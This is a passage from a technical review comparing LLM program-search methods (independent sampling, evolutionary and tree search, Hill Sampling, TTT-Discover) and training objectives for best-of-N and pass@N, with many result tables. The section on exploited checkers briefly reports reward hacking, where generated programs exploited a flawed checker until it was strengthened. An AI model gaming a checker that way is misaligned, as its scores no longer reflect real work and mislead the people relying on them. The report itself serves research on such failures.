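| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

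Search did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Scores typically vary between runs by about 0.01 on batch integration and about one point on forecasting, so chance could explain both of Claude Sonnet 4.6's differences and GPT-5's reversal. The other forecasting gains are much larger than this variation. Aygün and colleagues label the baseline as best-of-1,000 but give the search only 128 programs. If both figures apply to these runs, search did better with about an eighth of the samples, though each of its requests was longer because it included the parent program's code.

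Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Idea Search* that tree search can also stop improving. On batch integration, it typically did so at around 300 programs, with a mean score of 0.678 over five trials. When they broke published methods into small steps, such as "condition the decoder on batch ID", and added one or more of these steps to each request, the mean rose to 0.697. Choosing the steps at random gave the same mean as favouring those whose programs had scored well, so adding the steps seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen.

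The gain in the mean was only about as large as the variation between trials. The best score rose more, from 0.694 to 0.728, but Wang and colleagues ran five trials of each of several versions of their method and only five of plain tree search. More trials alone would raise the best score. All the results come from one task and one generator.

### Nine mathematical problems at 20 dollars each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Sequential conditioned sampling starts with 20 independent programs. It then writes nine more generations of 20, and each request includes three programs that ran successfully in the previous generation, with their scores. These three are chosen at random, regardless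 of score. After ten generations, the method starts again from scratch.

Each method had 20 dollars per problem and the same prompt, which contained little expert advice. The two simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve could also use cheaper Gemini 2.5 models and produced 500 to 800 programs for the money. AlphaEvolve's results are only for reference, because its budget is unknown and probably much larger:

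| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
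| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Every method reached the same value on two of these problems, so they are little help in comparing the methods. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling won four and lost three. Conditioned sampling also beat independent sampling on four problems and lost on two. The table therefore supports showing the generator earlier programs, but gives little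 support to ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate rules for choosing them.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so one lucky or unlucky run could change these counts. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run in parallel.

The pattern varied in other fields. On ten problems that call for a fast approximate solution, each method generated 50 programs, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on two, and conditioned sampling did so on six. First drafts in these competitions almost never ran without errors, so Gideoni and colleagues let the generator debug each program in both simple methods. Independent sampling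 therefore also needed feedback to produce working programs.

### Why the problem statement mattered more

Every method found 0.3521 for the uncertainty inequality, which suggests that the space they searched contained no better solution. The problem is to find how close to the origin a function and its Fourier transform can both become non-negative and stay that way. AlphaEvolve's version builds the function from four terms of a standard series, so a program only has to choose a few coefficients. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to make the calculation more stable. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482.

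The original search had improved the previous bound by 0.0002, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The new formulation improved it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much. By contrast, restricting the circle-packing problem to radii of at most 0.1 lowered the total from about 2.636 to 2.514, and all three methods found the same packing. People chose these formulations, and none of the systems could change them.

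Hints in the prompt may also have affected the results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints to use circles of different sizes, place circles carefully at corners and edges, and try particular optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. A difference at least this large in favour of the standard prompt would occur by chance one time in five, so the experiment is only suggestive.

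The same hints did not help the simple methods. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct errors their system made. In earlier work, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's packing with 1,000 samples when it was given an exact routine for computing the largest possible radii. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt may therefore measure the hints more than the search.

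### Always editing the best program so far

Hill Sampling, from Beck and colleagues, is the simplest form of the loop. The generator writes N edits of the best program so far. If the best edit scores at least as high as that program, it becomes the parent for later edits. The method keeps no other programs and does nothing to preserve variety.

Their baseline, repeated sampling, always edits the original starting program, so it is independent sampling with that program in the prompt. Both methods had the same number of completions, and Beck and colleagues ran each three times per problem. They show the scores only in charts, but describe the outcomes:

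| Problem | Generator | Completions per run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | gpt-oss-20b | 12,800 | Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score |
| Sums and differences of sets | OLMo 3.1 32B | 38,400 | No significant difference |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5,120 | Hill Sampling did best, and no run of repeated sampling matched its best run |

Methods that use the same number of completions can still use different amounts of compute. Still, Hill Sampling produced strong results with these open-weight models, which are small by current standards. Its best packing has a total of 2.635983085, while AlphaEvolve's has 2.635862756. The best earlier published method reached 2.635983077, so Hill Sampling leads it by less than one part in 100 million. On the overlap problem, where lower is better, Hill Sampling reached 0.380898 and AlphaEvolve 0.380923.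 That Hill Sampling run took about 36,000 completions, seven times as many as the runs in the comparison.

The sets problem shows how a search can get stuck. The goal is to find a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences but few distinct sums. Hill Sampling found its best score, 1.1095, in the second round and did not improve on it in later rounds. ShinkaEvolve stopped at the same score in the experiments of Gideoni and colleagues, even though independent sampling with a stronger generator reached 1.1237.

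Beck and colleagues blame the starting program, which searches only whole numbers below 250. The best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions, so small edits to that program do not produce anything close to them. In another run they removed the starting program, described the known solutions in the prompt and switched to gpt-oss-20b. The score rose from about 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the description from that of the new model.

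Removing the starting information had no effect on the best circle packing but made the overlap results much worse, so how much a good starting program helps can depend on the problem.

Beck and colleagues also tested many additions to the search on the overlap problem, such as keeping several top programs, adding dissimilar ones, evolving 64 separate populations, and showing the generator the output of its code. None helped significantly, and most made the results worse. But each run had only ten rounds of 512 edits, or 80 rounds of 64. Extra variety mainly helps a search that has stopped improving, and these runs may have ended before that happened.

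### Training raised the mean and lowered the maximum

The same experiments tested whether to train the generator during the search. Beck and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that changes a model's weights by trial and error. At each step they made 32 random changes to the weights and also applied each change in reverse, which gave 64 slightly different models. Each model wrote a program, and the checker scored it. They then moved the original weights towards the changes that had scored better than their opposites:

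new weights = old weights + constant × Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the i-th random change and Rᵢ is its score minus the score of the opposite change, on a standardised scale. The constant includes the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

On circle packing, training with a positive learning rate raised the mean score at the end of the run. But the highest score came with a learning rate of zero, when there was no training, only the random changes. Similarly, of the two Gaussian generators in the first section, the one with the higher mean had the worse best-of-N result once N was large. Training on average scores can reward the generator for writing safe programs that always work, but a record requires an unusual one.

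Random weight changes were also a worse source of variety than ordinary token sampling. On the overlap problem, the unchanged model with ordinary token sampling found a higher maximum than the models with randomly changed weights. On circle packing, Hill Sampling did better with ordinary token sampling than with random weight changes alone. Each noise level had only one run, which is too few to rank the levels precisely.

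Beck and colleagues then tried two corrections to the training. One scored each model by the best of eight programs instead of a single one, which is closer to the aim of finding a record. The other gave extra weight to the best-scoring changes. Neither made training beat repeated sampling from the untrained model. They also raised the sampling temperature whenever the outputs became less varied. This preserved the variety but did not significantly improve the best score, so the loss of variety alone does not explain why the best score was poor.

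These results cover one kind of training on models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. TTT-Discover, which trains a larger model during the search, still has a better result on the overlap problem (0.380876).

### Where search won by a wide margin

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for search. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot learns by trial and error. Someone has to decide what information the agent receives and what earns it a reward. Jaswal and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs that define both. To score each program, they trained three agents with it and measured how often the agents succeeded at the task.

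Their search ran for 30 rounds with one new program in each. The request contained a parent program and its success rate, other strong programs, and recent failures with their error messages. For comparison, they drew 30 independent programs from the same task description. The two grid tasks ask an agent to carry an object to the right place, first in one room and then across four. The robot tasks are keeping a four-legged robot upright when something pushes it and making an arm follow a moving target:

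| Task | Mean of 30 independent programs | Best program from search | The same program, retrained with ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, medium | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Grid, hard | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Robot arm | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

The first two columns of figures compare a mean with a maximum, which is unfair to independent sampling. Search should be compared with the best of the 30 sampled programs. Jaswal and colleagues plot that program without giving its success rate, and write that it "falls far short" of the search result on every task. For the grid tasks, its maximum possible success rate can be calculated from the mean. Thirty programs that average 2.1% have success rates adding up to 63%, so the best cannot exceed 63% even if all the others score zero. On the hard task, the limit is 24%. Search therefore beat the best of the 30 on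 both grid tasks.

However, search was unreliable on the hard task. Two of five separate runs reached 76% and 69%, but the other three stayed below 10%. The table shows the best run. The five runs still averaged at least 29%, above the 24% limit for the best of the independent programs.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the loop made search do better than independent sampling. Search gave the generator a good parent program, error messages and success rates, none of which were available in independent sampling. A generator given information about why its last reward failed may write a better one even without selection. On the four-legged robot, for example, an early program rewarded the robot for returning to its position only once it was upright. A later version removed that condition and added more information about position, and the success rate rose from 32% to 55%.

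### Where building on parents did not help

In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, Li (2026) found no such benefit when the task was to discover an equation from data. The tests covered 25 problems with three runs each, and every method had 100 requests per run. Li counted an equation as solved if its error was below one in a million on data outside the range used to find it. The errors are squared and scaled to the variation in the data:

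| Method | Median error outside the original range | Solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.049 | 16 |
| Editing selected parents | 0.045 | 16 |
| Combining several strong parents | 0.200 | 11 |
| Independent sampling, then a separate search over terms | 0.0000000047 | 50 |

Editing parents solved exactly as many equations as fresh sampling. Asking the generator to combine the best parts of several parents gave worse results, although nearly 99% of the equations it produced were valid. The quality of the first independent attempts predicted almost perfectly which runs would succeed. The 75 runs were too few to rule out a small benefit from using parents, but they showed nothing like the large gains on the grid tasks.

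The last row shows that search can help even when the generator does not do the searching. Li's method splits the independently generated equations into their terms and adds some standard mathematical terms. A conventional program then looks for the combination of up to six terms that best fits the data. This can produce a correct equation even if its terms come from different attempts. Repeating the procedure did not reliably improve the results.

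The language model accounted for only part of that success. The standard terms alone solved 35 equations, the model's terms alone solved 36, and the two together solved 50. Li developed the method on these same problems. On a fresh set of 90 runs, the standard terms alone solved 24 and the combination solved 23, so adding the model's terms no longer increased the number solved.

Li then turned to programs that pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, a type of task that FunSearch had made well known. On easy instances, no form of search was significantly better than independent sampling. On hard instances, with nine paired comparisons, the results were:

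| Method | Share of requests used | Excess bins | Wins and losses against independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | All | 3.91% | – |
| Editing parents for 20 generations | All | 3.57% | 5 and 3 |
| Evolving a stored population of programs | All | 3.36% | 7 and 0 |
| Combining two parents | A quarter | 3.20% | 8 and 0 |

Keeping several programs and combining them helped here, but repeatedly editing parents brought no clear gain. By contrast, combining parents was harmful with the equations, and Beck and colleagues found no advantage from extra populations. Nine comparisons with one generator are too few to explain why the results differ.

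### Which tasks suited search

Search can help if the scores point towards better programs and edits of a good parent reach the target more often than fresh attempts. The experiments suggest how far each task met these two conditions:

| Task | Do the scores point the right way? | Do edits build on the parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning interfaces | Yes, once a design succeeds sometimes | Yes, a useful signal or reward can stay while others change |
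| Circle packing | Yes, tiny improvements register | Yes, a better optimiser is still useful after the next edit |
| Scientific software | Mostly, though progress comes in jumps | Yes, a program can absorb steps from other methods |
| Sums and differences of sets | Not from the usual starting program | Only within a narrow family of sets |
| Uncertainty inequality, original version | Yes | Hardly necessary, since every method reaches the same value |
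| Equation discovery | Often not | Rarely, since useful terms tend to get lost between generations |

Equation discovery fails the first condition because many equations fit the available data equally well but give very different predictions elsewhere. In one of Li's problems, candidates with nearly the same error on the original data had errors outside it that differed by about five orders of magnitude. A parent equation with an excellent score may therefore have the wrong structure, and editing it improves the fit without correcting that structure.

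How much search helps also depends on the strength of the generator. GPT-5 alone did so well on batch integration that search could add little, and Aygün and colleagues expect the same to happen on other tasks as models improve. If a generator's attempts all score zero, search has no basis for choosing among them. The hard grid task was close to this, which may be why three of the five runs made little progress.

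### Exploited checkers and lucky scores

A search for the single highest score also tends to find any error in the checker. Beck and colleagues saw reward hacking on the sets problem and had to strengthen their checker, which came from an open-source project. The new version rejects duplicates, non-integer values, and numbers large enough to risk arithmetic overflow. Hill Sampling is especially vulnerable to checker errors because a false record immediately becomes the parent of every later program.

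Rounding errors matter once records differ only in the eighth decimal place. The usual checker for circle packing lets circles overlap by up to 10^−10. Increasing each of the 26 radii by half that amount adds 1.3 × 10^−9 to their sum, about a sixth of Hill Sampling's lead over the earlier published method. Beck and colleagues therefore allowed no overlap when they checked their record. Two rival results on the web failed this test. After Beck and colleagues shrank the circles in those results slightly to remove the overlaps, one still beat their record by about 10^−15.

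Random scores cause a different problem, because a lucky score on a small test will probably be lower next time. For example, Jaswal and colleagues chose the best of 30 robot programs on the basis of three training runs each, and its success rate fell on both robot tasks when they repeated the training with ten agents. A record packing, however, is still valid if a program finds it by luck, because anyone can save the coordinates and check them again.

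Gideoni and colleagues studied the same effect in the design of scaffolds, which are fixed sequences of model calls for answering a question. The searches scored each scaffold on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, with three attempts per question. They report that reducing the standard deviation of such a score to 0.5 percentage points takes more than 60 attempts per question, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three attempts. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would appear about 5 points better than it is.

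The results fit this estimate. On AIME 2025, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10 points. The accuracy of a simple majority vote, which had not been selected this way, fell by only about 5, so the extra drop in the scaffolds' accuracy is about what selection on noise would cause. Both ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling had chosen scaffolds that did worse than the majority vote. After ten evaluations of each, neither was better.

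As a remedy, Gideoni and colleagues suggest giving every scaffold a brief test and then testing the top 20% more thoroughly, which costs about half as much as testing them all thoroughly. When they did this and compared whole score distributions instead of averages, independent sampling found a better scaffold than any of the original searches had. That scaffold performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

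## What training does to the generator's best outputs

Independent sampling and most kinds of search leave the generator unchanged, so good outputs stay rare and users must repeat the work of finding them for every new prompt. With fine-tuning, developers sample and score many outputs during training, and if the training works, one or two samples per prompt are enough afterwards. But training can make good outputs common without making the best ones any better, and it can make the best ones rarer.

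### Better typical captions

Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this effect in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*. They first trained a model to imitate human-written captions of photographs, then tuned it with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. During tuning, the model writes several captions for an image, and a program scores them. Training makes a caption more likely if it scored better than the others and less likely if it scored worse. The score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human captions of the same image, with less credit for common phrases.

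Pinto and colleagues drew 10,000 captions each from the original and tuned models and averaged the score distributions over 1,024 images. More than half of the tuned model's captions scored above 125, compared with under 5% of the original's. If those rates held for every image, a 95% chance of getting at least one caption above 125 would require about five samples from the tuned model and at least 59 from the original.

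Tuning mainly removed the poor captions. The original model's top 1% of captions also scored very high, and with more than about 100 captions per image, its best captions were better than the tuned model's.

Nobody could pick out those excellent captions in practice, because computing CIDEr requires human captions of the image and a new photograph has none. Pinto and colleagues therefore tried the only other signal they had, the model's own probability for each caption. Choosing the most probable of N captions improved the original model's results as N grew, but even at N = 10,000 they were much worse than the tuned model's. A high probability shows that a caption is typical of what the model writes, not that it matches the image's reference captions well. With a good reward model, best-of-N from the original model could have been competitive.

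### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Many reasoning problems have answers that can be checked exactly, so developers can train generators on them directly. The generator attempts the problems, and training raises the probability of attempts that pass. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that had been trained this way. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (pass@1), but with many attempts per problem (large N), the base models solved as many or more.

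Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering pass@1,000. Suppose the base model solves each problem in the easier half of a benchmark with probability 0.1 per sample, and each problem in the harder half with probability 0.01. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 but lowers the second to 0.0001, average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while pass@1,000 falls from nearly 100% to 55%.

Training can lower the success rate on hard problems because all problems share the same model weights. The generator has few successful attempts to learn from on problems it almost never solves, while training on easier problems shifts it towards the kinds of solution that work on those.

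However, a base model's lead at large N may overstate its ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. A trained model that gives the same answer to a problem on every attempt doesn't benefit from lucky guesses in this way.

The comparison can also understate what training adds. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle the base model can already produce every solution. If training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred, it has only concentrated probability, but no user would have found that solution by sampling the base model. A more useful test is whether the trained model finds solutions that the untrained one would not find with the same budget.

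Later work suggests that the loss at large N depends on how developers weight the attempts. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems, using many weightings. They fitted each model's pass@N curve with the formula exp(−a(N + c)^(−b)), in which a larger b means extra samples help more. During training, b fell under every type of weighting except those designed to raise pass@N, which also gave the highest final pass@100 on both programming and mathematics.

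Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between pass@100 and entropy, a measure of how random the generator's token choices are. A generator can vary its wording a great deal without trying different solutions. Consistent with this, Beck and colleagues kept their outputs varied during training but did not significantly improve the best score.

### Training for best-of-N

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward. Developers who expect users to keep the best of N outputs can instead train to raise the reward of that best output. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, derive weights for several such procedures.

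For best-of-N, let F be the share of outputs that score below a given output. All N samples fall below that level with probability F^N. The derivative of this with respect to F is

weight = N F^(N−1)

This is how much more common outputs of that rank are among the winners of best-of-N than among single samples. Training multiplies each output's usual update by this weight:

| Share F of outputs that score lower | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 100 |
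|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 1 | 7.5 | 37 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 7.9 | 91 |

The weights average 1 over the distribution, so a larger N shifts the updates towards the highest-scoring outputs without making them larger overall. Developers estimate F from each output's rank in its training batch. The method is approximate because it largely ignores how making one output more likely changes the probabilities of the others. It also makes training noisier, since only a few outputs in each batch have large weights.

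Ousherovitch and Tewari tested it on a model that generates protein sequences, with two artificial rewards based on how strongly a protein repels water. The first reward has a low peak and a higher, narrower one, with a heavily penalised region in between. The second asks for a protein whose water repellence offsets that of a given protein. The table shows the expected best reward after ordinary training and after training for best-of-4:

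| N at test time | First reward: ordinary | For best-of-4 | Second reward: ordinary | For best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.18 | 9.73 | 7.26 | 5.82 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 11.33 | 7.70 | 7.49 |
| 4 | 5.30 | 11.92 | 8.02 | 9.05 |
| 32 | 10.06 | 12.16 | 8.89 | 9.94 |

On the second reward, training for best-of-4 produced worse single samples than ordinary training but a better best-of-N for N ≥ 4. The two Gaussian generators in the first section show the same trade-off between mean and spread. On the first reward, training for best-of-4 was better even at N = 1, because ordinary training had converged to the low peak, while the extra weight on top scores moved the generator to the high one.

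### Training for pass@N

For pass@N, the weight is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^N with respect to p, which is N(1 − p)^(N−1). At N = 16, a problem with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 13.8, one with p = 0.1 gets 3.3, and one with p = 0.5 gets less than 0.001. Problems that 16 attempts would almost certainly solve therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

Pass@K policy optimisation, which Walder and Karkhanis proposed in 2025, scores each attempt by how often the sets containing it succeed, where a set succeeds if at least one of its attempts is correct. Suppose the generator makes eight attempts at a problem and the aim is to raise pass@4. If only one attempt is correct, every set of four that contains it succeeds, compared with 43% of the sets that contain a particular wrong attempt. If four of the eight are correct, the figures are 100% and 97%. A correct attempt therefore scores much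 higher than a wrong one on the hard problem, but only slightly higher on the easy one.

A stricter rule, from Tang and colleagues (2025), rewards a correct attempt only when no other attempt in its batch succeeds. Decugis and colleagues point out that wrong attempts then get no weight and most batches contribute nothing.

Ousherovitch and Tewari applied a related weighting when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B to imitate correct answers to MATH problems. The standard errors are about two percentage points:

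| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| For pass@4 | 15.2% | 39.9% | 63.8% |
| For pass@16 | 14.5% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| For pass@64 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

Training for a larger N lowered pass@1 slightly and raised pass@64 by up to 7.8 points. These models learned from final answers without worked solutions, so some of the gain may come from a wider range of guesses. With reinforcement learning, training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%.

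Training can also focus too much on hard problems. Decugis and colleagues found that both pass@1 and pass@100 were highest when training focused on problems with success rates between 30% and 50%. When the weighting favours the hardest problems, much of a run can pass before the generator solves one, while problems on which it is making steady progress get too little weight. Their method, FADE, therefore emphasises hard problems early and shifts towards medium ones as success rates rise. On a programming benchmark, it beat the standard weighting and their best fixed alternatives at every N they tested.

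### An objective between the mean and the maximum

A search for a record needs one excellent output for one problem. TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keeps training the generator on that single problem while the search is running. It uses an entropic objective, which in units of reward is

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the reward of an output, E is the average over the generator's outputs, and β sets how much the top scores count. When β is small, the objective is approximately the mean reward plus β/2 times the variance of the reward, so it already favours spread. When β is large, the objective approaches the maximum reward, M. If a share q of outputs reaches M, those outputs alone contribute q e^(βM) to the average, so the objective is at least M − log(1/q)/β. For example, if β = 100 and one output in a million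 reaches M, the objective is within 0.14 of M.

During training, each output gets a weight of e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR). Suppose that four programs have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and β = 1. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39, 20.09 and 54.60, with an average of 21.20, so the weights are 0.13, 0.35, 0.95 and 2.58. Other values of β give:

| β | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Objective |
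|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 3.46 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 4.00 | 3.86 |

TTT-Discover subtracts 1 from each weight before updating the generator, so a program with a weight below 1 becomes less likely. At β = 1, the program with a reward of 3 becomes slightly less likely, although its reward is above the mean of 2.5. Ordinary training, which compares each reward with the mean, would make that program more likely.

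A fixed β favors the best program too weakly as the search approaches a record and the differences between rewards shrink. If the four rewards were only 0.1 apart, β = 2 would give the best program a weight of 1.32 instead of 3.46. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust β for each parent by limiting how far the weights may depart from equality. A later study, *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses a KL divergence of log 2 as the target. For the four programs, that gives β ≈ 1.45 and weights of 0.04, 0.17, 0.72 and 3.07. With rewards 0.1 apart, β rises to about 14.5 and the weights stay the same.

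### Training on a single open problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step, at an estimated cost of about $500. At each step, the method chose eight parents and had the generator make 64 attempts from each. Its rule for choosing parents resembles the one in Google's tree search, but judges a parent by the best program that came from it. The baseline, best-of-25,600, used the same model and the same number of attempts:

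| Problem | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.38091 | 0.38088 | 0.38092 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
| Fishing-net programming contest (higher) | 554,171 | 567,062 | 566,997 |
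| Production-planning contest, millions of points (higher) | 772.43 | 848.41 | 848.37 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (higher) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 on every problem in the table and the best earlier result on all but one. It did not set a clear record on a second chip-programming task, and with a smaller model it only matched the best known circle packing. Independent sampling alone improved on AlphaEvolve's overlap result. On the gene-activity data, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with the same model and number of attempts scored 0.70, close to TTT-Discover's 0.71, even though many of the AlphaEvolve version's attempts ran out of space before finishing.

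Because TTT-Discover combines training with search, these comparisons do not show how much training contributed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two on the matrix program, a kernel (a low-level program for a graphics chip) that does a type of multiplication used in protein-structure prediction. All versions had the same number of attempts:

| Training | Parents | Best running time, microseconds |
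|---|---|---|
| None | None (best-of-N) | 5,352 |
| Average reward | None | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | None | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adjusted β | Yes | 1,203 |

Without parents, even 50 steps of entropic training shortened the best running time by only 1.5%. Search without training shortened it by 61%, and adding entropic training to the search cut the remaining time by 42%. Training on the average reward added only 4% to what search had achieved.

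With the same search method and number of attempts, the trained generator found programs that the untrained one missed. A much longer search without training might have found them too. The experiment covers only one problem, apparently with one run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Losing variety during training

Training towards the top scores can still narrow the search. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (Riaz, Umer and colleagues, 2026), TTT-Discover ran on four mathematical problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 attempts per training round. By the fifth round, the variety of algorithms among its correct programs had fallen to 0.65 bits, equivalent to about 1.6 equally common types. A version that rewarded attempts on which several copies of the model disagreed kept 1.42 bits, or about 2.7 types, and its best solution was better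 on three of the four problems.

Riaz and colleagues blame the narrowing on training for expected reward, which favours safe outputs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because TTT-Discover's entropic objective favours the top scores. If training gives most of the weight to a few attempts that happen to use the same algorithm, the generator will drift towards that algorithm regardless of its long-term potential.

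Feng and colleagues tried a different bonus, which rewarded unusual tokens whose effect on the generator's internal state was hard to predict. They compared it with a matched version of TTT-Discover, averaging three runs per problem. The bonus improved the results on five of six mathematical problems and equaled the best known result on circle packing. The programs' code also varied more, but Feng and colleagues caution that this does not show that the programs used different ideas or that variety caused the improvement. In both studies, the researchers were testing methods they had designed themselves.

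### A study where more training seemed harmful

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion about training at test time. The task was again to write fast chip programs, scored by their speed-up over a reference program. Barnes fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on 80 such tasks, then compared two ways of using 320 attempts on five new ones. Best-of-N used 64 independent attempts per task. The alternative trained one generator on all five tasks together, with 32 attempts per task at each step, and kept the version with the highest success rate.

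In the run that Barnes reports in detail, the share of programs that were correct and faster than the reference changed as follows:

| Training steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful programs | 37.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 41.3% |

Barnes concludes that one or two training steps are best and that more make the generator concentrate on mediocre programs. But with 160 programs per step, each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the rise and fall could be noise. When Barnes trained on each task separately, four of the five did best within two steps, while the fifth improved from 37.5% to 56.3% at step 4.

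The headline comparison, 90% for best-of-N against 30.6% for training, also exaggerates the difference. The 90% is the share of 20 tasks on which at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. The 30.6% is the share of individual programs that succeeded, measured across five tasks and averaged over three runs. The comparable figure without training on those five tasks is 39.8%.

Even that gap of about nine points may not be due to training. The procedure kept the untrained generator if no later version did better, so the untrained generator cannot have averaged more than 30.6% in those runs either. On a second set of five tasks, the untrained generator's success rate was 36.9% in the best-of-N runs but only 17.5% at the start of the training runs. One training step lowered it to 16.3%, so nearly all of the gap existed before training.

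Barnes also measured how training changed the probability that the generator assigned to 320 existing programs, and reports that the generator grew more confident in the worse ones. But the published correlation between speed-up and negative log-probability became more negative, which, taken literally, means that faster programs became relatively more likely.

The evidence of harm is stronger for tasks outside the training set. After training on the first five tasks, the generator's success rate on the second five fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. This would matter if the trained generator were reused, but TTT-Discover needs only the best program from each run.

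Like the caption study, this one found that the generator's own probabilities are a poor guide to its best outputs. In ten cases, the least probable correct program was faster than the reference 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the most probable. Ten cases are too few to establish the difference, and the least probable program was the better choice on only nine of 19 tasks.

### Why the two studies disagree

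Barnes suggests that frequent, graded rewards make long training unnecessary, and that TTT-Discover benefits from it because its rewards are sparse. This cannot explain the disagreement, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used graded rewards, including the speed of chip programs, and state that their method currently requires them. The two studies differ in many other ways:

| | TTT-Discover | Barnes |
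|---|---|---|
| Attempts per problem | 25,600 | 64 |
| Training steps | 50 | Mostly 1 to 5 |
| Problems per trained generator | One | Usually five |
| Training objective | Entropic | Reward relative to the group average |
| Builds on parents | Yes | No |
| Longest output | About 30,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Measure of success | Best program found | Share of successful programs |

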